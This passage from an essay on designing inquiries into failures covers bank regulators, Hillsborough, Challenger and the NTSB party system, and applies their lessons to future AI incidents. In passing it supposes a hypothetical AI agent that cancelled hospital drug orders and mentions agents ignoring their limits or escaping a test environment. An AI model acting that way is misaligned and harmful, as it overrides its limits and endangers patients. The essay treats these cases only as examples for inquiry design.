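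The political scientist Hannes Gissurarson has made a broader case against the commission. A section of *The Impeachment Case Against Geir H. Haarde* (2023) called "A Biased Commission" points out how small Iceland is. In a country of about 320,000 people, almost anybody qualified to investigate the banks will know someone involved. In *The Impeachment of Geir H. Haarde, Part II*, Gissurarson also argues that the commission spared three people who were, by its own criteria, as responsible as those it accused.

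His strongest complaint, that Haarde alone took the blame, is about what politicians did with the report. Keeping the parties out of the commission kept them from influencing its findings, but they still decided whom to prosecute. Parliament voted separately on each of four former ministers and sent only Haarde to trial, by 33 votes to 30. Some Social Democrats voted to charge him but to spare ministers from their own party. In 2012 a special court convicted him on one minor count, failing to hold cabinet meetings on the crisis, and imposed no punishment.

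### A British regulator with reviewers looking on

The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) nearly collapsed in October 2008, and the British government rescued it. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which had supervised the bank, investigated whether to punish anyone. In December 2010 it announced in a short statement that it would not, and published no account of what had happened. After protests from the public and the House of Commons Treasury Committee, it agreed to write one.

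The committee appointed two outside reviewers, Sir David Walker, a senior banker, and Bill Knight, a lawyer, because it did not want to rely on the FSA alone to describe its own failings. They were to see the evidence and the drafts and tell the committee whether the report was a fair summary. Their role was similar to an assessor's, except that they answered to Parliament rather than to the authors. Both knew the field, and Walker had once chaired the FSA's predecessor.

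The report, published in December 2011, was more critical of the FSA than the agency's earlier silence had suggested. It blamed RBS's managers for holding too little capital, relying on short-term borrowing and buying much of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO after checks based on "two lever arch folders and a CD". It also called the FSA's supervision deficient and said that politicians had pressed the agency to be lenient with banks. Walker and Knight judged the account fair.

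Another reason for this candour was that the FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, had arrived only weeks before RBS failed, so he was mostly criticising other people's decisions. But the agency was more reluctant than the Treasury Committee to conclude that it should have stepped in to stop the ABN AMRO deal. The committee reached that conclusion in 2012, working from the FSA's evidence.

### The Federal Reserve and Silicon Valley Bank

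Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, supervised the bank. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led an internal review that took less than seven weeks. The Federal Reserve (2023) warns in the preface that a longer review might reach different conclusions.

Barr's review criticised the bank's managers and also the Fed, whose supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was and had done too little about the problems they found. In 2018 Congress had told the Fed to fit its rules more closely to each bank's size and risk. Barr's more disputed finding was that the way the Fed did this in 2019, along with a shift towards less assertive supervision, had weakened oversight. Like Turner, he was largely judging his predecessors, since he had taken office eight months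 before the bank failed.

The Fed also released a large amount of normally confidential supervisory material, so outsiders could check the review against it. According to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*, Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution criticized the review for not mentioning that the bank's chief executive had sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, the regional branch that supervised the bank.

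Michelle Bowman, a Fed governor, began calling for an outside review in June 2023. That October, she said the Fed's internal reviews had not reached fully consistent conclusions, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed’s Bowman seeks third-party review of bank failure response* (2023). She later succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, and in early 2026 the Fed hired Starling, a consulting firm, to conduct an outside review. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes Starling as external and independent, and Barr's review as quick, internal and limited in scope.

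Starling was independent of the people who wrote the 2023 review, but much less so of Bowman, who had ordered the new one and had voted for the 2019 rules. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) in February, opposition senators said they feared an attempt to shift blame away from that decision. A June letter, also from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cited the firm's links with Randal Quarles, who had designed the rules as vice chair. American Banker confirms that Quarles had done work for Starling. The firm also could not compel anyone to cooperate, and several former Fed employees refused to talk to it.

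Bowman announced the first results herself that September in *Initial findings from independent review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2026). According to Liezel Once's summary, *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (2026), the review found that supervisors knew or should have known of the bank's weaknesses by March 2022, and did not act because they felt that doing nothing was safer for them personally. It also found that the 2018 law had not caused the delay and that Quarles was not responsible. The Fed did not release the full report then, and a co-founder of Starling said the firm could not share it without its client's permission. The next month, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Fed who had chosen the outside experts who saw the report early, according to Law360's *Warren Presses Fed For Details Of Early SVB Report Access*.

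Bowman cleared Quarles on the grounds that he had left in October 2021, but this is a weak reason because his rules stayed in force. The finding about the law is also narrower than it sounds, because Barr had blamed the Fed's own choices in applying the law and a change in supervisors' attitudes. Both could have done harm even if the law itself delayed no one.

Starling's answer could still be right, even though it suited the client. In May 2023 American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* had already argued that the relaxed rules were largely unrelated to the failure and that the old ones would not have prevented it. Bowman had not hired the forum, but it was not politically neutral either. Its president is Holtz-Eakin, one of the dissenters on the financial crisis commission.

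Starling's second report, on 30 November 2026, shifted the emphasis. It found that supervisors had done a great deal but had not fixed the bank's weaknesses because authority was divided between the Fed's board in Washington and its regional banks, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026). It also found disagreement about how much authority the vice chair for supervision has, the post Bowman holds. The report draws on interviews with 16 employees of the San Francisco Fed, according to McMurray's *Did "inadequate talent" lead to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank?*. Starling plans two more reports, the last due in early 2027, according to *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 中财网.

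| | FSA on RBS, 2011 | Fed on Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Starling on Silicon Valley Bank, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | The regulator's staff | The regulator's staff | A firm the regulator hired |
| Outside check on the draft | Two reviewers chosen by a parliamentary committee | None | Some experts saw the first report early; how the Fed chose them is in dispute |
| Position of the official in charge | Arrived weeks before the failure | Arrived eight months before the failure | Had voted for the disputed rules |
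| Criticism of the regulator's own supervision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Political pressure or relaxed rules as a cause | Yes | Yes | The 2018 law did not cause the delays |

The two reviews of Silicon Valley Bank agree that supervisors foresaw trouble but failed to make the bank address it. They disagree about whether deregulation was partly to blame, and each review's answer suits the official who oversaw it. Members of the financial crisis commission had likewise agreed on much of what happened but disagreed about the cause that mattered most for the next law. Hiring an outside firm did not remove the problem, because a regulator's leader still chose the firm and decided when to publish its work.

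### What gets recommendations adopted

Jordan Tama, a political scientist at American University, studied several dozen US national security commissions for his book *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011) to learn why governments follow some commissions and ignore others. He found that commissions set up after a crisis led to more reform than those set up in calmer times to promote an issue, and that commissions with a narrow task also led to more reform. A crisis makes politicians want to act, and a commission that reports soon enough can give them something specific to do.

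He argues that bipartisan membership and unanimity give a commission a kind of credibility that presidents and congressional committees lack. If respected people from both parties endorse the same report, a politician can support its proposals without seeming to give in to the other side. The standard example is the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which had five members from each party and reported unanimously in July 2004. By December, Congress had passed a law reorganising the intelligence agencies largely as the commission had proposed.

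Some of the causation may run the other way, because commissioners find it easier to agree on proposals that both parties were already willing to accept, and those proposals would have had better prospects anyway. In addition, Tama's cases are about national security, where the parties had more common ground than on banking.

The financial crisis commission was poorly placed to influence reform. It had 22 topics to examine, a lopsided membership and a divided report, and it finished after Congress had already passed the main reform. But Congress had asked it for causes, not recommendations, so the adoption of recommendations is an odd way to judge it. A commission's influence also doesn't show whether its findings were right.

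Unanimity can also make a report less accurate. Ernest May, a historian who helped write the report on the 11 September attacks, later admitted that the drafters had balanced criticism of each administration with praise, not all of it deserved. Accepting this may have been reasonable to get the intelligence agencies reformed, but it would be a mistake in an inquiry whose readers mainly need to know which decision caused a failure so that they can avoid making the same one.

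### Matching the method to the dispute

Appointment by parties suits an inquiry that has to win votes for a new law or recommend a trade-off, such as one between safety and speed. People can legitimately disagree about values in such an inquiry, and those with competing values should take part. Party appointment can also help the inquiry get evidence, since a company will find it harder to dismiss a subpoena as a partisan attack when both sides have approved it. However, the American rule was flawed because it let the minority help block a demand for evidence but gave it no power to make one. A minority that suspects a cover-up needs the power to demand evidence more than the power to block a demand.

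Iceland's method is better for establishing facts, provided the country has public offices that people trust and the commission can see the records. An AI inquiry that used it would need more than one technical specialist. A judge and an ombudsman can recognize an evasive witness, but they would need a specialist to tell them whether a training change made an agent more likely to ignore its limits. With two or three specialists, the commission would still have technical expertise if one had to step aside after a careless interview.

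Self-examination is fast, and the people doing it already have the files. This makes it useful in the first weeks, when other organisations may be running the same risk. The RBS arrangement improves on it at little cost, but only if someone other than the regulator or company picks the reviewers and the reviewers can report separately. Putting a recent arrival in charge also helps, although newcomers have a reason to make their predecessors look bad.

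Balancing the seats between two sides has a particular drawback when the dispute is about facts. Each side gets a share of the members however weak its evidence, and appointers have an incentive to choose people who will not change their minds. The public then sees a six-to-four vote along party lines and may reasonably conclude that the question is a matter of opinion. The comparison of mortgage defaults was a factual matter, but it reached readers as one side's argument. An appointer who needs both sides' confidence in a factual inquiry could let each side object to nominees instead of choosing its own members. This would tend to exclude the most committed people, including some who know the subject best.

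## Whether to seat outside critics and past dissenters

The nominees most likely to draw objections are outside critics and past dissenters, who may also be the people who saw the failure coming. The argument for making them members rests on four premises:

- Critics know where to look, because they have already studied the organisation's weak points.
- They have no motive to excuse it.
- Victims trust them more than they trust officials.
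- Leaving them out rewards the people who saw the same danger and kept quiet.

Opponents of seating critics argue that critics have already made up their minds and may hold grudges. They also warn that including critics might lead a court to throw out the report and the company to stop cooperating. Several well-known inquiries have seated critics, and these provide some evidence for both sides.

### Critics and outsiders who took part

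The best evidence that a critic knows where to look comes from the Hillsborough disaster. On 15 April 1989 a crush at a football stadium in Sheffield killed 97 Liverpool supporters. The police commander had ordered the gates opened, but he told football officials that fans had forced their way in. Phil Scraton, a criminologist, began working with the bereaved families in 1990, co-wrote two reports and published a book on the disaster in 1999. According to The Independent's *The book that foretold truth of Hillsborough*, a police officer gave him a box of statements that the force had doctored.

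In 1997 the government had asked Lord Justice Stuart-Smith, a judge with no such history, to review any new evidence on the same subject, and he consulted the police archive. *The legacy of Hillsborough* (Scraton, 2013) recounts that he did not think the changes to officers' statements were an improper attempt to alter evidence. He found no basis for a new inquiry. Scraton later joined the Hillsborough Independent Panel, which began work in 2010. He led its research and was the main author of its report. The Hillsborough Independent Panel (2012) found that the police had significantly amended 164 statements and removed criticism of the police operation from 116 of them. The prime minister told Parliament that the alterations were already known but their full extent was not (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 12th September 2012*, 2012).

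This is close to a direct comparison between an investigator with a record of criticism and one without, but the two had different tasks. Stuart-Smith could consider only new evidence important enough to justify legal or disciplinary action, while the panel could examine everything that more than 80 organisations released. Scraton is also not a neutral source on Stuart-Smith. Still, Scraton already had a box of altered statements, which gave him a good reason to compare drafts with final versions across the whole police force.

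The panel also needed more than Scraton's knowledge. The finding that most damaged the original inquests was that 41 of the dead might have survived with better care. Bill Kirkup, a doctor on the panel, led that medical work. The nine members also included a former deputy chief constable, and the panel published its documents so that others could check them. The courts quashed the verdicts of accidental death, and in 2016 a new jury found that the victims had been unlawfully killed. Queen's University Belfast's *Beyond Hillsborough* notes that Scraton wrote 30 background papers for the families' lawyers, so the verdict was not wholly independent of his work. But lawyers for the police also contested the evidence before the jury for two years.

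Richard Feynman, by contrast, was an outsider with no record of criticism. He was a physicist at the California Institute of Technology when he joined the presidential commission on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in January 1986 after a launch in very cold weather. At a televised hearing, he clamped a piece of the rubber that sealed the booster rockets, put it in iced water and showed that it was slow to spring back. He also reported that managers expected NASA to lose a shuttle about once in 100,000 flights, while some engineers estimated about once in 100. NASA eventually lost two in 135. Feynman threatened to take his name off the commission's report unless it included his own critical account, which became an appendix.

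However, Feynman had help from an insider. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the commission, later said he had steered Feynman towards the effect of cold on the seals. Kutyna learned about it from another member, the astronaut Sally Ride, who had received NASA test data and wanted to protect her source. Feynman had no career at NASA to lose, so he could raise the point in public.

Past dissenters changed the course of the Challenger inquiry as witnesses rather than as members. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, had argued against the launch the night before, but the company's managers overruled them. Allan McDonald, who ran the booster project for Thiokol and had opposed the launch, told the commission about this at a closed session. The engineer Roger Boisjoly then gave the commission documents and testimony.

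The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the decision to launch Challenger. Her 1996 book argued that NASA staff had gradually come to accept damage to the booster seals as normal, mostly while following the rules. The book severely criticised NASA but partly defended managers whom the presidential commission had blamed. After the loss of Columbia in 2003, she testified to the investigating board, worked for it as a researcher and drafted a chapter comparing the two accidents.

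The chapter follows Vaughan's book closely. This shows that she had influence, but she could still have been wrong, since a scholar who already has a theory may see it everywhere. NASA's own records are better evidence that she was right. Foam had come off the fuel tank on more than 80% of the flights with usable pictures, and managers had come to regard the foam loss as a maintenance problem. Vaughan also had no vote, so she had to convince the 13 members who did.

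The US financial crisis commission seated critics with opposite views, including Brooksley Born, a past dissenter. In 1998, as head of the futures regulator, she publicly asked whether privately traded derivatives needed more rules. The treasury secretary, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the head of the securities regulator all opposed her, and Congress temporarily barred her agency from acting. In 2000, after she had left, a new law exempted most of these contracts from regulation. The commission's majority called that law a key turning point on the way to the crisis.

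Arthur Levitt, the securities regulator who had opposed Born, later expressed regret, which suggests that her warning was sound. It is harder to show that she improved the report, because the other Democratic appointees might have reached the same conclusion without her. The report also treats her defeat as one of the policy mistakes, so she helped judge a dispute she had lost.

Peter Wallison, an outside critic of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, warned in 1999 that the government might have to bail the two mortgage companies out, as it did in 2008. But by early 2009, months before his appointment, he had also published articles blaming the crisis on government housing policy. He had already answered the question the commission had to investigate, and he gave the same answer at the end. He did make one useful contribution, by pressing the commission to consider a count of risky mortgages by his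 ally Edward Pinto. The staff examined it, and their comparison of mortgage defaults contradicted his account of the cause of the crisis, even though he had been right about the danger of a bailout.

Wallison's example is relevant to AI inquiries because so many people have warned about so many kinds of AI failure that somebody will seem to have predicted almost any event. Appointing whoever looks prescient afterwards would partly reward luck. Scraton and Vaughan had a better qualification, which was years of detailed work on documents that others could check.

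### Motives, trust and silence

Critics usually have little reason to excuse the organisation, but they may have reasons to blame it. A harsh finding can help a critic sell a book, raise money for a campaign group or prove that they were right. Critics are useful mainly because their biases differ from the organisation's, so each side is likely to notice what the other overlooks. This helps only if the two sides have to convince each other or somebody else.

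Hillsborough suggests that victims trust a body more when it includes someone they know, although the panel did several other things to earn that trust. The Hillsborough Independent Panel's terms of reference required it to consult the families, and it showed them the documents first. The Home Office press release announcing its members stated that the panel had "the confidence of all interested parties". Stuart-Smith had lost the families' confidence at the start by comparing relatives who were late for a meeting to the fans at the match. One relative told Scraton that the judge's "mind was made up". He might have kept more of their trust just by being more tactful.

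A critic's signature may be most valuable when an inquiry clears the company of something. In Sulitzeanu-Kenan's experiment, an inquiry led by a judge gained little credibility from its standing when it cleared a government department. Readers might find it harder to dismiss the same conclusion from someone who had spent years criticizing the department, though the experiment did not test this.

Excluding past dissenters probably has little effect on whether staff object, because few engineers are thinking about a seat on a future inquiry when they decide. It has more effect on the pool of candidates, since the only insiders left are those who agreed with the disputed decision or said nothing. A panel drawn from them will tend to think the decision was reasonable at the time.

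### Experiments on real and assigned dissent

An inquiry could try to get the benefit of a critic without appointing one by asking a member to play devil's advocate and argue against the emerging view. Psychologists have compared devil's advocates with people who really disagree.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes an experiment comparing real dissent with a devil's advocate in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants in groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. All of them favoured a low sum. The researchers scripted the messages each participant saw to keep the arguments constant. Some participants read a case for a high award from someone who apparently believed it, and others read the same case from someone who had been asked to play devil's advocate. Participants who read the apparently sincere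 case considered both sides, while those who read the devil's advocate's case thought of more reasons for the view they already held.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether it mattered what a devil's advocate really believed. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and a dissenter working for the researchers typed identical comments in every version. In three versions she was asked to play devil's advocate, and participants either didn't know her own opinion, knew she disagreed with what she was arguing, or knew she agreed with it. None of these three versions significantly changed the number or quality of the solutions that participants proposed afterwards. Participants proposed more solutions, and more creative ones, only when she had dissented without being asked.

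An inquiry needs correct answers more than creative ones. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) measured something a little closer to correctness. They studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three, and measured how far each group sought out information that supported the option it already preferred. Groups whose members disagreed at the start did this less than unanimous groups. Real disagreement reduced the bias more than a devil's advocate did, though Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001), summarising their research, report that assigning one still helps.

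The most relevant figures come from *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), in which 135 groups of three students were asked to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. In most groups, each student had only part of the information, and the best candidate looked mediocre until the students combined what they knew. Information is often divided in the same way in an investigation, where one person has the logs and another knows what managers said.

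| Members' opinions before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and nobody was right | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and at least one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with about 15 minutes and 54% for unanimous groups. So a dissenter can be useful even when wrong, though a correct one is much more useful. The researchers did not assign students to groups fully at random, because they needed some who already preferred the best candidate. An earlier experiment of this kind, by Stasser and Titus in 1985, found no benefit from disagreement.

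Other studies offer more support for using a devil's advocate. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* reports that groups using one considered more options and chose better than groups using two other methods, one of which relied on expert advice. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) found that groups were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing option when they combined real disagreement with a devil's advocate. An inquiry whose members already disagree might therefore still benefit from assigning the role.

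These experiments support appointing members who disagree with each other, but not necessarily members who have attacked the company. The students had formed their opinions less than an hour earlier and had no reputation at stake, whereas a critic who has argued the same position for ten years will be harder to persuade. An appointer could also get real disagreement from two experts who have criticised no one but whose first guesses about the cause differ. Members who disagree also have to work together. The two critics on the Fukushima commission were the only members of their working group, so each worked with someone who shared their view.

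### How the law separates views from prejudgment

Courts have spent decades deciding when an outspoken person can still judge a case. For British public inquiries, section 9 of the Inquiries Act 2005, *Requirement of impartiality*, bars a minister from appointing anyone with "a direct interest" in the matters under inquiry or "a close association with an interested party", unless the appointment could not reasonably be regarded as affecting the panel's impartiality.

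That list does not include having opinions. The government's *Inquiries Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005) say that expertise in a subject would not usually count as a direct interest, and that in specialised fields it may be hard to find anyone without some connection to those involved. The minister must also consider the balance of the whole panel. The notes say that the panel need not represent every interested group, but that ministers should avoid choosing members whose combined backgrounds tilt them towards one viewpoint. One critic among five members would therefore be easier to defend than four. The act sets no criteria for choosing individuals beyond impartiality, as the law reform charity JUSTICE points out in *When Things Go Wrong* (2020).

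British courts apply a more general test of apparent bias, which Lord Hope set in the House of Lords case *Porter v Magill* (2001). According to Oxford University Press's *Chapter 5 Notes on key cases*, the test is whether a "fair-minded and informed observer" who had considered the facts would see "a real possibility that the tribunal was biased". In that case, an auditor had investigated the sale of council homes in London at a discount that cost the council £31 million. He held a press conference before he had finished, and the council leader, Shirley Porter, argued that this showed bias. The Lords thought the press conference unwise but found no apparent bias.

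A later case made the imaginary observer slightly slower to suspect bias. The New Law Journal's *Judiciary bias* (2008) describes this person as neither complacent nor unduly suspicious. A Palestinian asylum seeker had objected to a judge who belonged to a Jewish lawyers' association, because its magazine had published hostile views of the Palestine Liberation Organization. The Lords refused to assume that the judge shared those views, but one of them said he would have found apparent bias if she had endorsed them herself. Hostility towards one of the parties is thus more likely to disqualify someone than a strong opinion about the subject.

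American courts draw a similar line. In the D.C. Circuit's *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1970), the commission had accused a finishing school of misleading advertising. While the case was before him, the commission's chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, told newspaper publishers in a speech that mocked advertisements for becoming an air hostess "by attending a charm school". The court sent the case back. It asked whether a disinterested observer might conclude that Dixon had "in some measure adjudged the facts as well as the law" before hearing the case. It also reasoned that a public statement can commit the speaker to a position and make it hard to reach a different conclusion later.

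Ten years later the same judge, Edward Tamm, wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Association of National Advertisers, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1980). Another chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had repeatedly criticised television advertising to children, and advertisers wanted him off a proceeding to write new rules about it. The court let him stay, holding that someone making rules for the future is disqualified only by clear and convincing proof of "an unalterably closed mind" on the critical issues. The stricter *Cinderella* test applies to judging what a particular party did in the past.

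An incident inquiry establishes what a company did, which resembles judging a case, and recommends safeguards, which resembles making rules. Critics with firm opinions on regulation are therefore better suited to writing recommendations than to deciding the cause. American courts demand less of bodies that only investigate than of those that impose penalties, so neither the standard for judging nor the one for rulemaking would automatically bind an AI inquiry, but both are sensible guides.

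The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which the Columbia board avoided, goes further by requiring committees to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". In 2020 a federal judge ruled that a presidential commission on policing had broken this requirement because its members all came from law enforcement. Courts disagree about how far they can enforce the requirement, since it is not obvious which viewpoints a committee needs.

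Larkfield is an invented company whose agent cancelled hospital drug orders. Under these tests, a researcher who had written that no AI agent should handle medical orders without human approval could sit on the panel, because she only has a view on the subject. A researcher who had announced that Larkfield's retraining caused the cancellations could not, because she has decided the case, or at least appears to have. The engineer who warned about the retraining was right, but he could not sit either, because the panel would have to judge whether managers should have listened to him.

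Appointing critics therefore carries a real risk of legal challenge, but so does appointing people with ties to those under investigation. Britain's inquiry into child sexual abuse lost its first two chairs in 2014 because of their family or social ties to establishment figures. According to Family Law, the home secretary accepted that the impartiality rule in section 9 applies even to inquiries set up outside the act. A panel of people on good terms with AI executives would be at least as open to challenge as one that included critics. Members can reduce the risk by staying quiet until they report, since the auditor, Dixon and the economist on Iceland's commission all drew objections for what they said while their cases were open.

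A company that dislikes a member can refuse to cooperate with a voluntary inquiry, but not with one that can compel evidence. The Hillsborough case is somewhat reassuring because the police and dozens of other organisations gave documents to a panel that included their best-known critic, though the government had already committed itself to disclosure. A voluntary body could let the company object to a nominee in writing, but somebody else should decide, as the European Commission does with its outside experts.

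### The ties of former AI company staff

In AI, the most likely past dissenters are former employees, who may have obligations to the company that Scraton never had to the police, or Vaughan to NASA. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to disparage it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had left without signing and expected to give up shares worth most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised, and the company said it would not enforce the terms.

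A former employee who still owns equity in the company loses money if a harsh report lowers its value, and one who gave up equity to speak freely may resent the loss. A non-disparagement agreement lets a member sign a favourable report but not a critical one. A confidentiality agreement may stop a member from sharing with colleagues the knowledge that made them worth appointing.

The appointer can deal with some of this by getting a written release from the company before the work starts. The release should let the member share relevant information with the rest of the body and sign any report. Shares are harder to deal with, because shareholders in a private company often can't sell when they like. If the member can't sell, a non-voting role is safer. Whistleblower laws are not a substitute for a release. California's SB 53, for example, protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers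 to the authorities or to responsible people within the company, but it doesn't name private review panels as recipients.

Many dissenters also now work for organisations with an interest in the result. Jan Leike, who criticised OpenAI's safety culture when he resigned in 2024, moved to Anthropic, one of its main competitors. Kokotajlo founded a group that publishes forecasts of dangerous AI, and Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, founded an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies. Their organisations would benefit, respectively, from a finding that a competitor was careless, that AI is dangerous or that companies need auditors. These interests don't show that their judgment is poor.

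Dissent on one subject is also weak evidence of competence on another. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025, frustrated with limits on what his team could publish, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). He reportedly described a tension between doing research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". OpenAI denied suppressing research. Brundage had also said it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. Their experience would help an inquiry decide how far to trust the company's published accounts, but it would be of little help in explaining why an agent escaped its test environment.

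Former staff have mostly asked for the freedom to speak rather than for seats on investigative bodies. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies to drop agreements that bar criticism over risk-related concerns and to let staff raise such concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They did not say who should run that organisation or whether people like them should belong to it.

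### Roles without a vote

Most of what critics and dissenters contribute does not require a vote, and an appointer has several other roles to offer.

| Role | Access to confidential evidence | Influence on the report | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | Full | Votes and can dissent | A critic with views on the subject who has not announced the cause |
| Assessor | As much as the members need advice on | Advises | A specialist with a tie to the company or a rival |
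| Staff member | Broad | Drafts text that members may change | A scholar who has studied the organisation |
| Witness | Usually only their own | Gives evidence | A dissenter whose warning is part of the story |
| Peer reviewer | The draft and its main evidence | Comments before publication | A critic who has already published an explanation |
| Party | What the investigators share | Supplies facts and comments | An organisation with relevant engineers |

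The notes to the Inquiries Act explain that ministers may count assessors when judging a panel's expertise but not its balance, because the members alone are responsible for the report. Adding a critic as an assessor would therefore not balance a panel of five friends of the industry. Staff can have more influence than members or assessors, because whoever writes the first draft decides what members argue about. For that reason, the report should name any outside scholars who drafted parts of it.

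The natural role for someone who objected to the decision under investigation is as a witness. McDonald and Boisjoly were valuable because they had taken part in the argument over the launch, but that also meant they could not have judged it impartially. However, a witness can't control how investigators use the evidence. The engineer from Larkfield might testify for a day and then find his warning reduced to a footnote. Letting him read the relevant part of the draft and publish a reply would give him some protection without giving him a vote.

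It is reasonable to seat an outside critic who passes the legal tests if critics are a minority and an equally expert member starts with a different explanation of the failure. A critic should not chair the body, because the chair usually has the most control over staff and drafting. If no critic qualifies, the appointer should still look for members who disagree about the likely cause, and let the critics question the draft before it is final.

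## Using the company's engineers without giving the company control

The people who can answer questions about a failed system usually work for the company that made it. They know what each log entry means, which test might reproduce the fault and which documents exist, but their salaries and reputations may depend on the answers. The NTSB, the US accident board, has for decades let manufacturers and airlines help collect the facts but not decide the cause. It has little choice but to use their help. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the agency has about 400 employees for about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus about 500 accidents in other kinds of transport.

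### How the NTSB's party system works

The rules are in part 831 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), and guidance attached to the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative* adds practical detail. The investigator in charge of a case chooses the parties. An organisation can be a party only if its employees, activities or products were involved in the accident and it can supply qualified technical staff. In an aviation case, only the Federal Aviation Administration has a right to take part. Where practicable, a party must send people who were not directly involved in the accident.

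No one may represent a party if they hold a legal job or also represent claimants or insurers. The guidance also excludes journalists, most corporate executives and, in all but extremely rare cases, outside consultants.

Each representative signs a statement promising to withhold nothing relevant from the NTSB and to take part to improve safety, not to prepare for a lawsuit. The representative also agrees that the party will not claim legal privilege in court over anything it received through the investigation.

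The investigator in charge then divides the work among groups, each led by an NTSB employee. Members must tell the leader what they find before they tell their employer's coordinator. They write field notes together and sign them before leaving the scene. A member who disagrees with something still signs, but records the objection. The group leader later writes a factual report. Members can comment on the draft, but the leader does not need their agreement.

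Parties help gather the facts, but NTSB staff do the analysis and write the report, and the NTSB alone decides how and when anyone tests the evidence. A party, such as the manufacturer, may submit its own written proposals for the findings, probable cause and safety recommendations by a set date. It should send copies to the other parties, and the NTSB puts the proposals in the public file. Parties cannot speak to the board members at the meeting where they vote.

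Two other NTSB rules seem especially useful for AI. If a party reviews its own procedures because of the accident, it must tell the investigators about the review and give them the findings, so a company cannot keep a candid post-mortem to itself and give the NTSB a milder one. A witness may bring one representative to an interview. The representative can be a lawyer but may not argue for the witness's employer.

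### RAND's criticism and the lobbying over Flight 587

By the late 1990s the system had prominent critics. In 1996 TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board, and investigators came to suspect fuel vapour in the centre tank. Boeing was a party to the investigation. In 1980 it had studied overheating around the same tank in a military version of the 747, but the NTSB did not receive that study until 1999. The engineers helping with the case may not have known about the study, but the delay was just as harmful either way.

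Jim Hall, the NTSB's chairman, had by then commissioned a study of the agency from RAND, a research organisation. Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (1999) put the cost at $400,000. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (2000), the full version of the study, describes using both quantitative and qualitative methods. Because parties were a routine part of major investigations, the study had no natural comparison group to show what the NTSB would have found without them. It is therefore better evidence about how the party system worked than about whether it changed findings.

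*Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000, shorter version) concluded that the party system worked well under most circumstances, but that its built-in conflicts of interest could damage an investigation's integrity or appear to. The Congressional Research Service (2006) quotes the study's explanation that concern had grown along with the potential losses from a major crash and the importance of NTSB findings in lawsuits. Federal law keeps the board's report out of a trial for damages, but lawyers can still use the facts its staff collected. An airline or manufacturer that expects to be sued therefore helps to assemble the evidence, while the people suing it have no representative in the investigation. Kahl (2001), reviewing the study for an air disaster group in *The Book Shelf*, adds that information was not always forthcoming, and that investigators had to "ask the right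 question" and be able to recognise a wrong answer.

RAND's main proposal was to make academics and private consultants an integral part of the party process. The NTSB would first survey laboratories and universities for useful expertise, then sign standing agreements with them. RAND also wanted better training and staffing, because an agency without enough expertise of its own has to depend on others. Kahl reports another suggestion, that claimants and their lawyers should be able to ask the NTSB to reconsider a finding when a lawsuit uncovers new evidence.

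Before the study came out, Hall had defended the system in *Remarks of Jim Hall, Chairman*. He doubted that such a small agency could finish its investigations on time without the parties' skills, unless it received far more money. Flight International reported that after publication he accused the White House budget office of endangering the public by ignoring his requests for more investigators. This was a fair answer on staffing, but it did not address RAND's complaint that the agency was "insular" and failed to use expertise in universities and other agencies.

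The changes that followed were modest. The NTSB opened a training academy in 2003, but the Congressional Research Service reports that classes filled less than 10% of available classroom time in the 2005 fiscal year. The agency also made a formal agreement with NASA and worked closely with several defence laboratories. But outside experts still had only supporting roles in 2006, and the 2022 rules still reserve party status for organisations involved in the accident.

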